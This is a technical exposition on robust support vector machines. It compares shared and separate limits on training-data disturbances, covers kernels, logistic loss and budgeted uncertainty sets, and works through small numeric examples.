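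To find the total disturbance that a soft-margin SVM with constant C guards against, one can compare the slopes of its penalty ½‖w‖² and the penalty c‖w‖ at the solution w*. The slope of ½‖w‖² is ‖w*‖ times the slope of ‖w‖, so after dividing the objective by C,

c = ‖w*‖/C.

On the five points, C = 1 gives w = 5/7 again, so this SVM protects optimally against a total disturbance of about 0.71. Choosing C sets a disturbance budget even when the user chooses it only for accuracy, but the user learns the size of the budget only after training.

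Dimitris Bertsimas and Apostolos Fertis found the same equivalence independently, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Fertis's 2009 MIT doctoral thesis, *A robust optimization approach to statistical estimation problems*, which Bertsimas supervised, describes the two discoveries as simultaneous. It also considers uncertainty sets of other sizes and structures, and proves that they too turn the SVM problem into one with a penalty.

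Similar results already existed for regression, where the task is to predict a number. El Ghaoui and Lebret showed that least-squares regression with a limit on the total disturbance of the data matrix is equivalent to regression with a penalty on the weights. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, credit them with what seems to be the first such result. The hinge loss needs a separate argument because it is flat above a margin score of 1, where a small disturbance changes nothing. Non-separability ensures that at least one point is on the sloping part.

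### When the classes can be separated

If some classifier gives every training point a margin score above 1, even the point with the lowest score absorbs part of the budget. The hinge loss is zero, and the worst-case loss is

max(c‖w‖∗ − (min m_i − 1), 0),

where min m_i is the lowest margin score. This is less than c‖w‖∗, so the penalty overstates the worst case.

Whether this changes the trained classifier depends on the geometric margin, min m_i/‖w‖∗, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest point, measured in the norm that limits the disturbances. Multiplying w and b by the same positive factor multiplies every score by that factor but doesn't change the boundary or the geometric margin. If the geometric margin is larger than c, a large enough factor makes min m_i at least 1 + c‖w‖∗, so the worst-case loss is zero.

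Removing the +1 point at −0.5 from the example makes the other four points separable. The closest points with opposite labels are at 1.2 and −0.4, so the largest possible geometric margin is 0.8, with the threshold at 0.4. For c = 0.5, the two training problems have different solutions:

| | w | b | Hinge loss plus c‖w‖∗ | True worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM solution | 1.25 | −0.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
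| A min-max solution | 3.33 | −1.33 | 1.67 | 0 |

Both classifiers have their threshold at 0.4, so they make the same predictions. But the min-max problem has many other solutions, because any threshold strictly between 0.1 and 0.7 gives zero loss if the weight is large enough. The SVM's only solution puts the threshold midway between the classes. When the budget is small compared with the gap, the penalty therefore selects the midway threshold, although protection against the budget does not require it.

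The equivalence also holds for separable data if the largest geometric margin is smaller than c. If a classifier's scores are all above 1, its worst-case loss is 1 + c‖w‖∗ − min m_i, and c‖w‖∗ is larger than min m_i because the geometric margin is below c. Shrinking w and b by a common factor therefore lowers the loss until the lowest score reaches 1. So every min-max solution has a point with a score of at most 1, and for such classifiers the penalty is exact. In the four-point example with c = 1, both problems give w = 1.25 and b = −0.5, with a loss of 1.25.

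Without an extra penalty, we can therefore solve the min-max problem by first checking whether any classifier separates the data with a geometric margin above c. If one does, scaling it up gives a loss of zero. If the largest margin is below c, an ordinary SVM gives the solution. With an extra penalty r, we can minimize the exact worst case directly. The worst-case loss is the largest of m losses, one for each point that could receive the budget. Each of these losses is convex in w and b, so the problem is convex if r is.

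The distinction matters in practice because data with more features than points are almost always separable. The SVM objective is still an upper bound on the worst case for such data, whatever the margin. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues obtain the penalty without a condition on separability by limiting how far the data distribution may move on average, as a later section describes.

### Kernels under a shared limit

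The proof uses only inner products and norms, so it also works in the space where a kernel SVM finds its linear boundary. If the mapped points φ(x_i) are non-separable there and the sizes of their disturbances add up to at most c, then the robust problem is the ordinary kernel SVM with penalty c‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector in that space.

But real errors occur in the measurements, not in the kernel's space, and Xu and colleagues connect the two in their Lemma 7. Suppose that the squared distance between φ(x) and φ(x′) is at most f(‖x − x′‖²), where f is continuous, never decreases and has f(0) = 0. Then an error δ in the measurements moves the mapped point by at most √f(‖δ‖²). Such an f exists for every continuous kernel if the measurements stay within a bounded region.

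The lemma applies to one point at a time, and a limit on the total disturbance carries over well to the feature space only for some kernels. With a Gaussian kernel of width α, an error δ moves the mapped point by at most ‖δ‖/α, so errors whose norms total c move the mapped points by a total of at most c/α. A kernel SVM with the penalty (c/α)‖w‖ therefore guards against these errors, however many points there are.

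The kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖) behaves differently because it magnifies small errors. If one point is off by 1, its image moves by 1.12. If a hundred points are each off by 0.01, every image moves by 0.14, for a total of 14.1. The total measurement error is 1 in both cases, but the budget in the kernel's space must be more than twelve times as large to cover the second. Xu and colleagues mention an extreme case, a kernel that equals 1 when x = x′ and 0 otherwise. With this kernel, even the smallest error moves a point's image by √2, and the classifier gives the same label to every new item that doesn't coincide with a training point.

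For radial kernels, whose value g(‖x − x′‖) depends only on distance and falls as distance grows, errors of size up to √(2g(0) − 2g(c)) in the kernel's space can raise a score at least as much as errors of size up to c in the measurements, and often more. Theorem 14, in an appendix to the same paper, makes the stronger but incorrect claim that both can raise the score by exactly the same amount.

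The weight vector w = φ(x), with a Gaussian kernel, α = 1 and c = 1, is a counterexample. The score of x is 1, and no change to the measurements can raise it, because no point is more similar to x than x itself. In the kernel's space, a disturbance of the permitted size 0.89 can point along w and raise the score to 1.89. That space also contains sums and multiples of images, most of which are not near the image of any point, but the published proof assumes that images of real points come arbitrarily close to every position in it. As with separate limits, protection in the kernel's space therefore covers more than errors in the measurements.

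More recent work accepts this excess in exchange for easier computation. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, study kernel regression with the squared loss and a separate limit for each point. When the errors are in the measurements, finding the worst one is generally intractable. When they are in the kernel's space and have size at most δ, the worst squared error at a point is

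(|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)²,

where f is the regression function and ‖f‖ its norm. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that this is an upper bound on the worst case over all measurement errors that move the mapped point by at most δ. Their table of such errors seems to contain a slip for the Gaussian kernel, since it has δ where their definition of distance requires δ². With α = 1 and δ = 0.1, the printed formula promises protection against errors of up to 0.32, but the correct figure is 0.10.

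#### Separability with the Gaussian kernel

A Gaussian kernel can separate any training set unless two identical points have different labels. The kernel theorem assumes that the data are not separable, which is almost never true with this kernel. Xu and colleagues note that when the data are separable, the penalty is only an upper bound on the worst case.

This exception is narrower than it looks, because the geometric margin is at most half the distance between any two points with opposite labels. The Gaussian kernel places all points less than √2 apart, so the margin is always below 0.71. The min-max problem and the SVM therefore have the same solutions for any budget of 0.71 or more in the kernel's space. If the classes overlap, a much smaller budget is enough. For example, with α = 1, a +1 point and a −1 point whose measurements are 0.1 apart limit the margin to 0.05.

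### Choosing the penalty from the shape of the disturbance

The penalty is the largest value of w·δ over the atomic set, so the set's shape determines how the SVM should penalize its weights. The last column of the table uses c = 1 and the weights w = (3, 4) from the earlier dual-norm example.

| Errors that one point could have | Penalty | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length at most c | c times the Euclidean length of w | 5 |
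| Every feature off by at most c | c times the sum of the absolute weights | 7 |
| Absolute errors adding up to at most c | c times the largest absolute weight | 4 |
| An ellipse with half-axes 0.1c and c | c√((0.1w_1)² + w_2²) | 4.01 |

The sum of absolute weights is a popular penalty because it sets many weights to exactly zero. Under a shared limit, it is the right choice if an error can change every feature of a point by the full amount at once. The error can then change the score through every feature with a nonzero weight, so it helps to use few features.

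The usual Euclidean penalty is appropriate when errors are equally large in all directions. Otherwise, an ellipsoid is more suitable. In the table, errors in the first feature are at most a tenth as large as errors in the second, so a large weight on the first feature adds little to the resulting penalty. Dividing each feature by the size of its typical error turns the ellipsoid into a ball, so the ordinary penalty is then correct. Xu and colleagues use this to interpret the common practice of rescaling all features to the same variance before training. From the robust point of view, this amounts to assuming that features with a larger spread also have larger errors.

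Errors can also be correlated across features. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a classifier sorts pictures taken under very different background light. A change in the light can alter every pixel greatly but almost equally. The atomic set therefore requires that the length of δ be at most c_1 and that the length of what remains, after subtracting the average change from each pixel's change, be at most c_2, which is much smaller than c_1.

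For a picture of two pixels with c_1 = 1 and c_2 = 0.1, the penalty is 1.41 for the weights (1, 1) and 0.14 for the weights (1, −1). The first classifier adds the brightness of the two pixels, so its output changes with the lighting. The second subtracts the brightness of one pixel from that of the other, so a change that affects both equally cancels out. A Euclidean penalty would be the same for both classifiers. For any number of pixels, training with this set is a second-order cone program.

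This approach requires knowing something about the errors. When that knowledge is missing, Xu and colleagues suggest in the 2008 version of their paper splitting the training sample into two equal halves and treating one as a disturbed copy of the other. The differences between the halves then indicate which directions need the most protection. But these differences also include ordinary variation between items, so the resulting set reflects variation in the sample more than measurement error.

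*On Robustness and Regularization of Structural Support Vector Machines* (Torkamani and Lowd, 2014) extends the link between shape and penalty to classifiers with structured outputs. Such a classifier predicts several connected labels at once, such as the part of speech of every word in a sentence. It computes features from the input together with each candidate output and chooses the output with the highest weighted score.

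Torkamani and Lowd consider disturbances of these features and prove that robust training again equals ordinary training with an added penalty. For ellipsoidal sets, the penalty comes from the dual norm, as in the two-class case. For sets with flat faces, it is linear in the weights after a transformation that depends on the constraints defining the faces. The two kinds of set can also be combined. On real data whose distribution had drifted between training and testing, the robust version did better than the ordinary structural SVM.

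### Logistic loss

For logistic regression, c‖w‖∗ is only an upper bound on what a shared limit adds to the loss, even when the data are non-separable. The logistic loss is convex, so the adversary still does best by giving the whole budget to one point, now always the one with the lowest margin score because the loss is steepest there. But the slope is always less than 1 in magnitude, so lowering the score by c‖w‖∗ raises the loss by less than c‖w‖∗.

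For the five points with w = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, applying the whole budget to the point at −0.5 lowers its score from −0.5 to −1.5 and raises its loss from 0.97 to 1.70. The total loss rises from 2.01 to 2.74, whereas the undisturbed loss plus the penalty is 3.01.

The size of the gap has a simple limit. Subtracting the true increase from c‖w‖∗ gives

log(1 + exp(min m_i)) − log(1 + exp(min m_i − c‖w‖∗)),

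which is less than log(1 + exp(min m_i)). On non-separable data the lowest score is never positive, so the penalty overstates the worst case by less than log 2, or about 0.69, regardless of the number of points and the size of the budget. Next to the total loss on thousands of points, this is usually negligible. Logistic regression with a norm penalty is thus very nearly a robust classifier in the same sense as the SVM, although its solution need not be exactly the min-max one. When the data are separable and the lowest score is high, the gap can be much larger, as it can with the hinge loss.

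## Choosing between separate limits and a shared limit

Xu and colleagues proposed the shared limit because they considered separate limits "overly conservative". Limits are too conservative if they allow disturbances that will not occur, because guarding against those disturbances makes the classifier worse. Whether separate limits are too conservative depends on how large they are and on where the errors come from.

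### The smallest box that contains the budget

Suppose a trainer knows only that the disturbances add up to at most c. Any single point could then be off by c, so separate limits cover every possible case only if each limit is at least c. But limits of c also allow all m points to be off by c at once, for a total of mc, which is m times the most that can occur. Xu and colleagues conclude that these separate limits lead to a penalty coefficient as large as mc, whereas the shared limit leads to c.

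The box adds at most mc‖w‖∗ to the total loss. It adds the full amount only if every margin score is at most 1, because some or all of the disturbance to a point beyond the margin adds no loss. For the five points with w = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, the upper bound on the total loss is 2.1 + 5 = 7.1, but the worst loss over the box is 5.3, still well above the 3.1 under the shared limit. In a larger data set, if 150 of 1,000 points have scores of at most 1, the box adds at least 150 times as much loss as the shared limit does.

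Xu and colleagues also object that the coefficient mc depends on the number of training points, m. This is not necessarily a fault, because the total hinge loss also grows with m. With separate limits of a fixed radius, doubling the data set does not change the balance between fitting the data and guarding against disturbance. With a fixed shared budget c, doubling the data set halves the weight of the penalty relative to the loss. That is appropriate if the extra data bring no extra error, for example when an attacker can make only a limited number of changes. If every new reading has its own error, c has to grow with m.

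### The largest box inside the budget

The comparison comes out differently if the two sets allow the same total disturbance. If no point is off by more than c/m, the total cannot exceed c, so

box with radius c/m ⊂ shared limit c ⊂ box with radius c.

In the earlier picture of two points on a line, the smaller box is a square inside the diamond, with its corners on the diamond's edges. Enlarging the set cannot lower the worst loss, so the shared limit is at least as cautious as the smaller box. For the five points with w = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, the worst loss is 2.5 for the smaller box, which has a radius of 0.2, and 3.1 for the shared limit.

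The radii need not be equal. *Ensemble Methods for Robust Support Vector Machines using Integer Programming* (2022) gives each point its own radius and describes different radii as reasonable when the features of some points have a different magnitude or when the application suggests it. Any box whose radii add up to c lies inside the shared-limit set, and together these boxes make up the whole set. A shared limit therefore protects against every way of dividing the same total into separate limits, which is useful when the trainer doesn't know which points are unreliable. If the trainer does know, a box with suitable radii gives the same protection where it is needed without adding unneeded protection elsewhere.

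For a given classifier, counting points is often enough to tell which limit is more cautious. Let k be the number of points with a margin score of at most 1, and n the number with a score below 1 + ρ‖w‖∗. Separate limits add between kρ‖w‖∗ and nρ‖w‖∗ to the loss, while a shared limit adds c‖w‖∗ if the data are non-separable. The shared limit is therefore less cautious when c is below kρ and more cautious when c is above nρ. In the five-point example with ρ = 1, k is 2 and n is 4, and the two limits give the same worst loss at c = 3.2.

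### An example with 22 points

These comparisons use a fixed classifier, but the choice of set also affects which classifier training produces. Suppose ten points at x = 1 have the label +1 and ten points at x = −1 have the label −1. There is also one mislabeled point at each place. The data look the same if we reverse the axis and swap the labels, so we can take b = 0. For w ≥ 0, the ordinary hinge loss is

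20 max(1 − w, 0) + 2(1 + w).

The loss falls from 22 at w = 0 to 4 at w = 1 and then rises, because larger weights only increase the loss on the two mislabeled points. A shared limit of c = 1 adds w to this loss. The best choice is still w = 1, with a worst-case loss of 5.

The enclosing box has ρ = 1, so the true position of all 20 correctly labeled points could be 0. The worst loss is 22 + 4w, which is smallest at w = 0, so training returns a classifier that ignores the feature. The box with the same total as the shared limit has ρ = 1/22, so the correctly labeled points stay at least 21/22 away from zero. A weight of w = 22/21 is enough to keep their loss at zero, and the worst loss is about 4.19.

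The next table continues the comparison at equal totals.

| Total disturbance | w, shared limit | Worst loss, shared limit | Radius with the same total | w, separate limits | Worst loss, separate limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.045 | 1.05 | 4.19 |
| 11 | 1 | 15 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| 17.6 | 1 | 21.6 | 0.8 | 5 | 20 |
| 22 | 0 | 22 | 1 | 0 | 22 |

Every classifier in the table with a positive weight has its threshold at zero, so they all make the same predictions. They differ in their guarantees and in the size of w, which grows with the radius until it drops to zero.

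Under both kinds of limit, the best weight drops to zero when the total allowed disturbance reaches 18. For weights between 0 and 1, the worst loss under a shared limit c is 22 − (18 − c)w, so a positive weight no longer reduces the loss once c reaches 18. With a separate limit of radius ρ on each point, the worst loss over the same range is 22 − (18 − 22ρ)w, and the best weight falls to zero at ρ = 9/11. Across the 22 points, that radius also allows a total of 18.

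The mean position of the +1 points is 9/11, and that of the −1 points is −9/11. Moving every point by 9/11 can make the two means coincide, which takes a total of 18. When the two classes have equally many points, w = 0 becomes the best choice under both kinds of limit once the total is large enough to make the class means coincide. This happens because every score is below 1 for small weights, so each disturbance has its full effect. With unequal classes, the total needed can differ between the two kinds of limit. On the five points, it is 2.7 under a shared limit and 3.375 under separate limits.

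If we replace each of the 22 points with ten copies, the shared budget at which w drops to zero rises to 180, but the per-point radius stays at 9/11. More data therefore helps against an attacker with a fixed total budget, but not against an error that can affect every new reading as much as the old ones.

### Getting the larger box by accident

A trainer can start with a shared limit but solve the problem for the enclosing box by mistake. Solvers usually need a separate variable ξ_i for the loss of each point. In an ordinary SVM, minimizing the sum of these variables is equivalent to minimizing the total hinge loss directly. With disturbances, the mistake is to require each ξ_i to be at least as large as the loss of point i for every disturbance in the set. The shared limit allows a disturbance of size c on any single point, so each ξ_i must cover a disturbance of that size, and their sum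 covers all of these disturbances at once. On the 22 points with c = 1, this changes the answer from w = 1 to w = 0.

Gorissen and den Hertog (2011), in *Robust Counterparts of Inequalities Containing Sums of Maxima of Linear Functions*, found the same problem in other applications of robust optimization. They list five works on inventories, supply chains and production planning that combine one variable per term with a budget shared across terms, and only one of these mentions that the result is too cautious. Using one variable per term is exact when the set is a product, because all the terms can then reach their worst values together. Gorissen and den Hertog cite Xu and colleagues' result as a special case in which a joint set also has an exact formula.

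One exact remedy is to let the loss variables take different values for different disturbances. The total loss is convex in the disturbances, so checking the corners of the set is enough. For five points on a line, the shared limit has ten corners, since each point can receive the whole budget in either direction. Nejati, in *Adjustable Robust Optimization Reformulations for Support Vector Machines*, also proposes a two-stage method for SVMs, in which some variables take their values only after the disturbance is known. The method includes a "global" uncertainty set for the features, meant to better reflect how data vary in practice.

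The harm from the mistake varies. Roos and den Hertog (2017), in *Reducing conservatism in Robust Optimization*, studied linear programs in which every constraint must hold for every disturbance in the set. They name two causes of excessive caution: treating each constraint on its own, and allowing no violation at all. In some of their test problems, guarding against errors of 1% in the standard way worsened the objective by more than 4%. Their alternative protected against more than half of the uncertainty while worsening the objective by 0.1%. Because it addresses both causes, these figures do not show how much of the improvement comes from no longer treating constraints separately. Only the first cause applies to an SVM, because the hinge loss already allows points to violate the margin with a penalty.

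### Two meanings of "correlated"

Xu and colleagues use "correlated" in two senses, which makes their argument harder to follow. When they criticize separate limits for allowing a correlated disturbance to skew all the data, they mean that the errors can all do damage together. They also say that the disturbances in their own sets may be correlated, but here they mean that a large error at one point leaves less room for errors at the others. Neither sense is statistical correlation, since the min-max problem assigns no probabilities to disturbances.

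Separate limits permit a common skew but do not assume one, since they also permit errors in random directions or no errors at all. A shared limit restricts the total size of the errors but not their directions, so it also permits a small common skew. With c = 1, for example, all five points can be off by 0.2 in the most damaging direction.

Neither separate limits nor a shared limit can require the error to be the same for every point. Suppose an instrument drifts, so that every reading is off by the same unknown amount, at most 1 in either direction. For the 22 points, the best protection against this drift is w = 1/2, with a worst loss of 13. To cover the drift, separate limits need ρ = 1 and a shared limit needs c = 22. Both give w = 0, because they also cover cases where the two classes move toward each other. The set of common drifts constrains the points jointly, but it is outside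 the family that Xu and colleagues studied because it never allows one point to be off alone. The ordinary norm penalty is therefore not exactly equivalent to protecting against these drifts.

### The worst case under a shared limit can be unrealistic too

With separate limits, the worst case requires many errors to be correlated with the labels, which random errors rarely are. With a shared limit, it can be a single large error. If 1,000 readings are each off by at most 0.1, a shared limit must allow a total of 100 to cover them. The worst case is then one reading that is off by 100, which the instrument cannot produce.

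This disturbance may not cause a new mistake. In the five-point example with c = 1, the points at −0.5 and −0.4 are equally good targets for the adversary. But the classifier already misclassifies the first, so only an attack on the second adds a mistake.

A shared limit also has less influence on the position of the boundary. On non-separable data it adds c‖w‖∗ to the loss wherever the points lie, so it does not change the best b for a fixed w. Separate limits can change the best b, because moving the boundary changes how many points have a loss that a disturbance of size ρ can increase.

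A classifier trained against an unrealistic worst case can still be good, because different assumptions about the errors can lead to the same training problem. *A Simple Geometric Interpretation of SVM using Stochastic Adversaries* (2012) considers an adversary who disturbs the training data at random instead of choosing an exact disturbance. For two classes, training a classifier to withstand this adversary is again equivalent to training an SVM. Using an SVM therefore does not require assuming that one badly wrong record is the main danger.

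Xu and colleagues use their theorem to explain why an ordinary SVM often does better than a classifier with separate limits when the noise is neutral, an observation they attribute to Trafalis and Gilbert. Excessive caution is a plausible explanation if the radius was large. But with a small enough radius, a classifier with separate limits is less cautious than the SVM, so a comparison at one radius and one penalty cannot establish which kind of limit is better.

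### Matching the set to the source of the errors

The table below shows how much caution each kind of set adds for different sources of error. It uses the five points with w = 1 and b = 0. The second column gives the worst loss the stated errors can cause. The other two columns give the worst loss over the smallest set of each kind that covers those errors.

| Possible errors | Actual worst loss | Separate limits | Shared limit |
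|---|---|---|---|
| One unknown record is off by up to 1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Two unknown records are each off by up to 1 | 4.1 | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| Every reading is off by up to 0.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Every reading is off by up to 1 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Every reading is off by the same amount, up to 1 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Only the +1 points are off, each by up to 1 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 5.1 |

Separate limits describe sensor noise more closely than a shared limit does if every reading has an error of roughly the same size. Xu and colleagues state that separate limits give a considerably more pessimistic result when the aim is to bound the total loss with a stated probability, but this is not true of evenly spread noise. If each of m readings is off by exactly 0.1 in a random direction, the total disturbance is always 0.1m. A shared limit must then be at least 0.1m to cover the noise, and a limit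 that large allows every disturbance that separate limits of 0.1 allow.

When the distribution of the noise is known, it may be better to minimize the average loss than the worst one. Tzelepis, Mezaris and Patras (2015), in *Linear Maximum Margin Classifier for Learning from Uncertain Data*, replace each training point with a normal distribution that has its own covariance matrix. If s_i is the standard deviation of w·δ_i and a_i = 1 − m_i, the expected hinge loss of point i is

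a_iΦ(a_i/s_i) + s_iφ(a_i/s_i),

where Φ and φ are the distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. For the five points and errors with standard deviation 1, the expected total is about 2.80, compared with 2.1 for the recorded data. The covariance matrices can come from the data source, as with medical records that list both the mean and the variance of repeated measurements.

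Ginodi (2011), in *Gaussian Robust Classification*, combines the average with a worst case. The noise at each point is normally distributed, and an adversary chooses its covariance matrix, subject to a limit on the sum of the variances. Each point has its own limit, so this is again a product set, but of distributions instead of fixed disturbances. In Ginodi's experiments, the resulting classifiers did as well as SVMs and sometimes slightly better.

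When measurements drift systematically, the right choice depends on whether the drift differs between the classes. In the earlier example of a laboratory that uses a different machine for each class, the worst case under separate limits could really happen, so setting each point's limit to the largest possible drift is not too cautious. If one machine measured everything, both separate and shared limits are too cautious, and it is better to model the drift as the same unknown shift for every point.

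A shared limit of c = kR suits training data with a few corrupted records, at most k of them, each wrong by up to R. It gives the exact worst loss for any classifier that has at least k points with a margin score of at most 1. The trainer doesn't need to know which records are wrong, but R must not be too large. For example, typing 12 instead of 1.2 makes an error of 10.8, and a shared limit of that size leads to w = 0 on the five points. With more clean data, the classifier can tolerate a larger limit, but if the error has no realistic bound, the trainer needs to find and remove the bad record.

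**An adversary with limited effort.** A shared limit fits a single attacker whose effort grows with the total change to the data. It fits less well when many people each disguise their own items, as spam senders do, because one sender's effort does not use up another's. Separate limits suit that case better, with a radius of zero for legitimate mail because its senders are not trying to deceive the filter. The last row of the table shows this case, where +1 means spam.

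### Identifying the set in a published formula

Papers sometimes describe these sets incorrectly, so it is safer to check the formulas. If a paper gives only the robust counterpart, the position of ‖w‖ shows which set it uses. ‖w‖ appears inside every hinge term or margin constraint if the limits are separate, and once outside the sum if the limit is shared.

Ginodi's thesis shows why this check is useful. The abstract describes Xu and colleagues' model as one in which an adversary moves points within a ball of fixed radius, which suggests separate limits. But the first chapter gives the correct formula, which bounds the sum of the norms. The thesis also uses "box-uncertainty" for a ball around each point, which fits the meaning of "box" as a product over points.

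Tzelepis and colleagues correctly report that Xu and colleagues studied sets that are not box-type, but then define a non-box-type set as the Cartesian product of the uncertainty in each input, which is the definition of a box-type set. They also state that the result has a penalty term on each constraint, whereas Xu and colleagues' formula has one penalty in the objective.

Nguyen and colleagues, who also attribute a model with separate limits to Xu and colleagues, note that their problem becomes the ordinary soft-margin SVM when every limit ρ_i is zero. This is because their objective also contains the penalty ½‖w‖². In the model that Xu and colleagues showed to be equivalent to the SVM, the only penalty comes from the shared limit c, so setting c to zero leaves only the hinge loss to minimize.

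## Other joint limits, and which of them can be solved efficiently

A shared limit of c allows a single point to be off by all of c, even if no instrument could make an error that large. Separate limits rule that out, but they allow every point to be off by its full limit at once. Several other limits lie between these two. Some lead to training problems about as easy to solve as an ordinary SVM, but for others it can be impractical even to find the worst case for a given classifier.

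### At most Γ disturbed points

Suppose that at most Γ of the m points are wrong, each by at most ρ, and nobody knows which. For a given classifier, the adversary disturbs the Γ points whose losses would rise most if their margin scores fell by ρ‖w‖∗. For the five points with w = 1, b = 0 and ρ = 1, the increases are 1 at −0.5, 1 at −0.4, 0.8 at 1.2, 0.4 at −1.6 and 0 at 2.5. The worst loss is 2.1 + 1 + 1 = 4.1 for Γ = 2 and 4.9 for Γ = 3. It is 3.1 for Γ = 1, the same as with a shared limit of 1, and 5.3 for Γ = 5, the same as with separate limits.

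Training needs a formula that a solver can handle without sorting. Let d_i be the increase at point i. The sum of the Γ largest increases equals the smallest value, over all q ≥ 0, of

Γq + Σ_i max(d_i − q, 0).

No choice of q makes this too small, because each d_i is at most q + max(d_i − q, 0), and adding up any Γ of these inequalities gives the expression or less. Setting q to the Γ-th largest increase makes the two sides equal. Adding the hinge loss of point i to max(d_i − q, 0) gives the largest of 0, 1 − m_i and 1 − m_i + ρ‖w‖∗ − q. Robust training therefore minimizes

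Σ_i s_i + Γq

subject to s_i ≥ 1 − m_i, s_i + q ≥ 1 − m_i + ρ‖w‖∗, s_i ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0.

In the example with Γ = 2, q = 0.9 gives s_i = 1.6 at −0.5, 0.7 at −0.4 and zero elsewhere, for a total of 2.3 + 1.8 = 4.1. Apart from the norm, the program needs only one more variable than an SVM and one more constraint per point. As with separate limits, it is a linear or second-order cone program, depending on the norm. The same steps work for logistic regression, where the worst loss for Γ = 2 is about 3.26.

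Optimization researchers call such sets budgeted. *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) traces them to a 2003 paper by Bertsimas and Sim. The usual derivation replaces the adversary's maximization with its dual, in which q is the multiplier of the budget. *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) gives this derivation for a single linear constraint whose coefficients share the budget.

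Applied to one training point, that version lets at most Γ of the point's features be wrong. If each point has its own such budget, the limits are still separate, and ρ‖w‖∗ becomes ρ times the sum of the Γ largest absolute weights. For w = (3, 4) and ρ = 1, this is 4 when one feature can be wrong and 7 when both can. A "budgeted" limit can therefore be either separate for each training point or shared among them.

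#### Limiting each error and the total

When Γ is a whole number, a limit of Γ points gives the same worst-case loss as two limits applied together, ρ on each disturbance and Γρ on their total. The two limits also let the adversary spread smaller errors over more than Γ points, but this never does more damage than full errors on Γ points, because the loss is convex in the size of each error. The results can differ when Γ is not a whole number. For Γ = 2.5, the program gives 4.5 on the five points, but the worst loss under the two limits is 4.4.

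Ardestani-Jaafari and Delage (2015) proved a general result of this kind in *Robust optimization of sums of piecewise linear functions*. Their linear program is exact if the budget is a whole number and each term of the sum has its own disturbance. They name the SVM as one application of their framework, although their main interest is inventory planning.

Limiting both the number of disturbed points (Γ) and the size of each disturbance (ρ) avoids the unrealistic worst case that a shared limit allows. If an instrument gets at most 50 of 1,000 readings wrong, each by at most 0.1, the total error is at most 5. A shared limit of 5 would let one reading be off by 5, which the instrument cannot produce. Setting Γ = 50 and ρ = 0.1 keeps every error to at most 0.1.

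However, the extra limit often doesn't change the trained classifier. If at least Γ points have margin scores of at most 1, the adversary adds Γρ‖w‖∗, the same as under a shared limit of c = Γρ. To check for this, one can train an ordinary SVM with that c and count the points with scores below 1. If there are at least Γ, the two objectives are equal at the SVM solution and at all nearby classifiers. Both objectives are convex, so the SVM solution is also optimal for the Γ-point limit.

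On the five points, Γ = 2 and ρ = 1 pass this test, and training gives w = 5/7 and b = 1/7 with a worst loss of 3.5. With Γ = 4 and ρ = 0.5, c is again 2, but only two scores are below 1 at the SVM solution. The Γ-point program gives w = 10/9 and b = 2/9, with a worst loss of 3.22 instead of the SVM's 3.5. The larger weight gives the points at 1.2 and −1.6 enough margin that an error of 0.5 there causes no loss. Both classifiers have their threshold at −0.2, so they make the same predictions and differ only in the guarantee.

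### Limiting the sum of squares

Another joint limit requires √(‖δ_1‖² + … + ‖δ_m‖²) to be at most c. If the size of each disturbance is its Euclidean length, this square root is the Frobenius norm of the matrix whose columns are the disturbances.

Suppose the adversary chooses k points to damage. The squares make one large error more expensive than several small ones with the same total, so the best plan is an equal error of c/√k at each point, for a total of c√k. The best targets are the points with the lowest margin scores. The worst loss is therefore the maximum, over k from 0 to m, of

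(sum of the k largest values of 1 − m_i) + c√k‖w‖∗.

A poor choice of k can only underestimate the worst loss, so the maximum over k is exact. Sorting the scores once is enough to find it. For the five points with c = 1, the best k is 3, and the worst loss is 1.9 + 1.73 = 3.63. This loss occurs when the points at −0.5, −0.4 and 1.2 are each disturbed by 0.58.

Limiting the root of the sum of squares suits errors spread over many readings better than limiting the plain total. In the earlier example of 1,000 readings, each off by up to 0.1, the errors can add up to 100, but the root of the sum of their squares is at most 3.16. A limit of 3.16 still lets one reading be off by 3.16, which is too much, but far less than the 100 allowed by a limit on the total. With ‖w‖∗ = 1 and 150 points at scores of 1 or less, a limit of 100 on the total adds 100 to the loss of non-separable data, while the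 limit on squares adds at least 38.7 and separate limits of 0.1 add at least 15.

Unlike a shared limit, a limit on squares does not give an SVM with a fixed penalty, because the factor √k depends on the classifier. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, in *Robust Optimization*, note that an SVM with the penalty c√m‖w‖ gives an upper bound, which is 4.34 on the five points. They also give an exact second-order cone program with one constraint for each k. Each constraint has a term for every training point, so 1,000 points produce about a million terms. For large data sets, it takes less computation to sort the scores at the current w and b, find the best k, and take a step down the slope of the expression for that k.

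Ben-Tal and colleagues also consider a limit on the largest singular value of the disturbance matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch a vector of length 1. This is a weaker restriction than the same limit on the Frobenius norm. With two features, for example, a limit of 1 on the largest singular value allows two points to each be off by 1 in perpendicular directions, although the Frobenius norm of this disturbance is about 1.41.

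The worst-case hinge loss is the same whether the limit is on the disturbance matrix's largest singular value or on its Frobenius norm. A linear classifier's scores change only when points move along w, so the part of a disturbance perpendicular to w doesn't affect the loss. When all points move along w, the two quantities are equal.

### The assumption behind the formulas

These results are all special cases of a general one from Ben-Tal and colleagues. They assign each training point i a number v_i and take the weighted sum of the score changes, Σ_i v_i(w·δ_i). They assume that the largest value of this sum, over all disturbances of unit size, is a product φ(w)ψ(v), where φ(w) depends only on the classifier and ψ(v) only on the numbers v_i.

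For the hinge loss, they further assume that ψ does not change if the points are reordered or some v_i change sign. Let c_k be the value of ψ when k of the v_i are 1 and the rest are 0. With disturbances scaled up to size ρ, the worst loss is the maximum over k of

(sum of the k largest values of 1 − m_i) + ρc_kφ(w).

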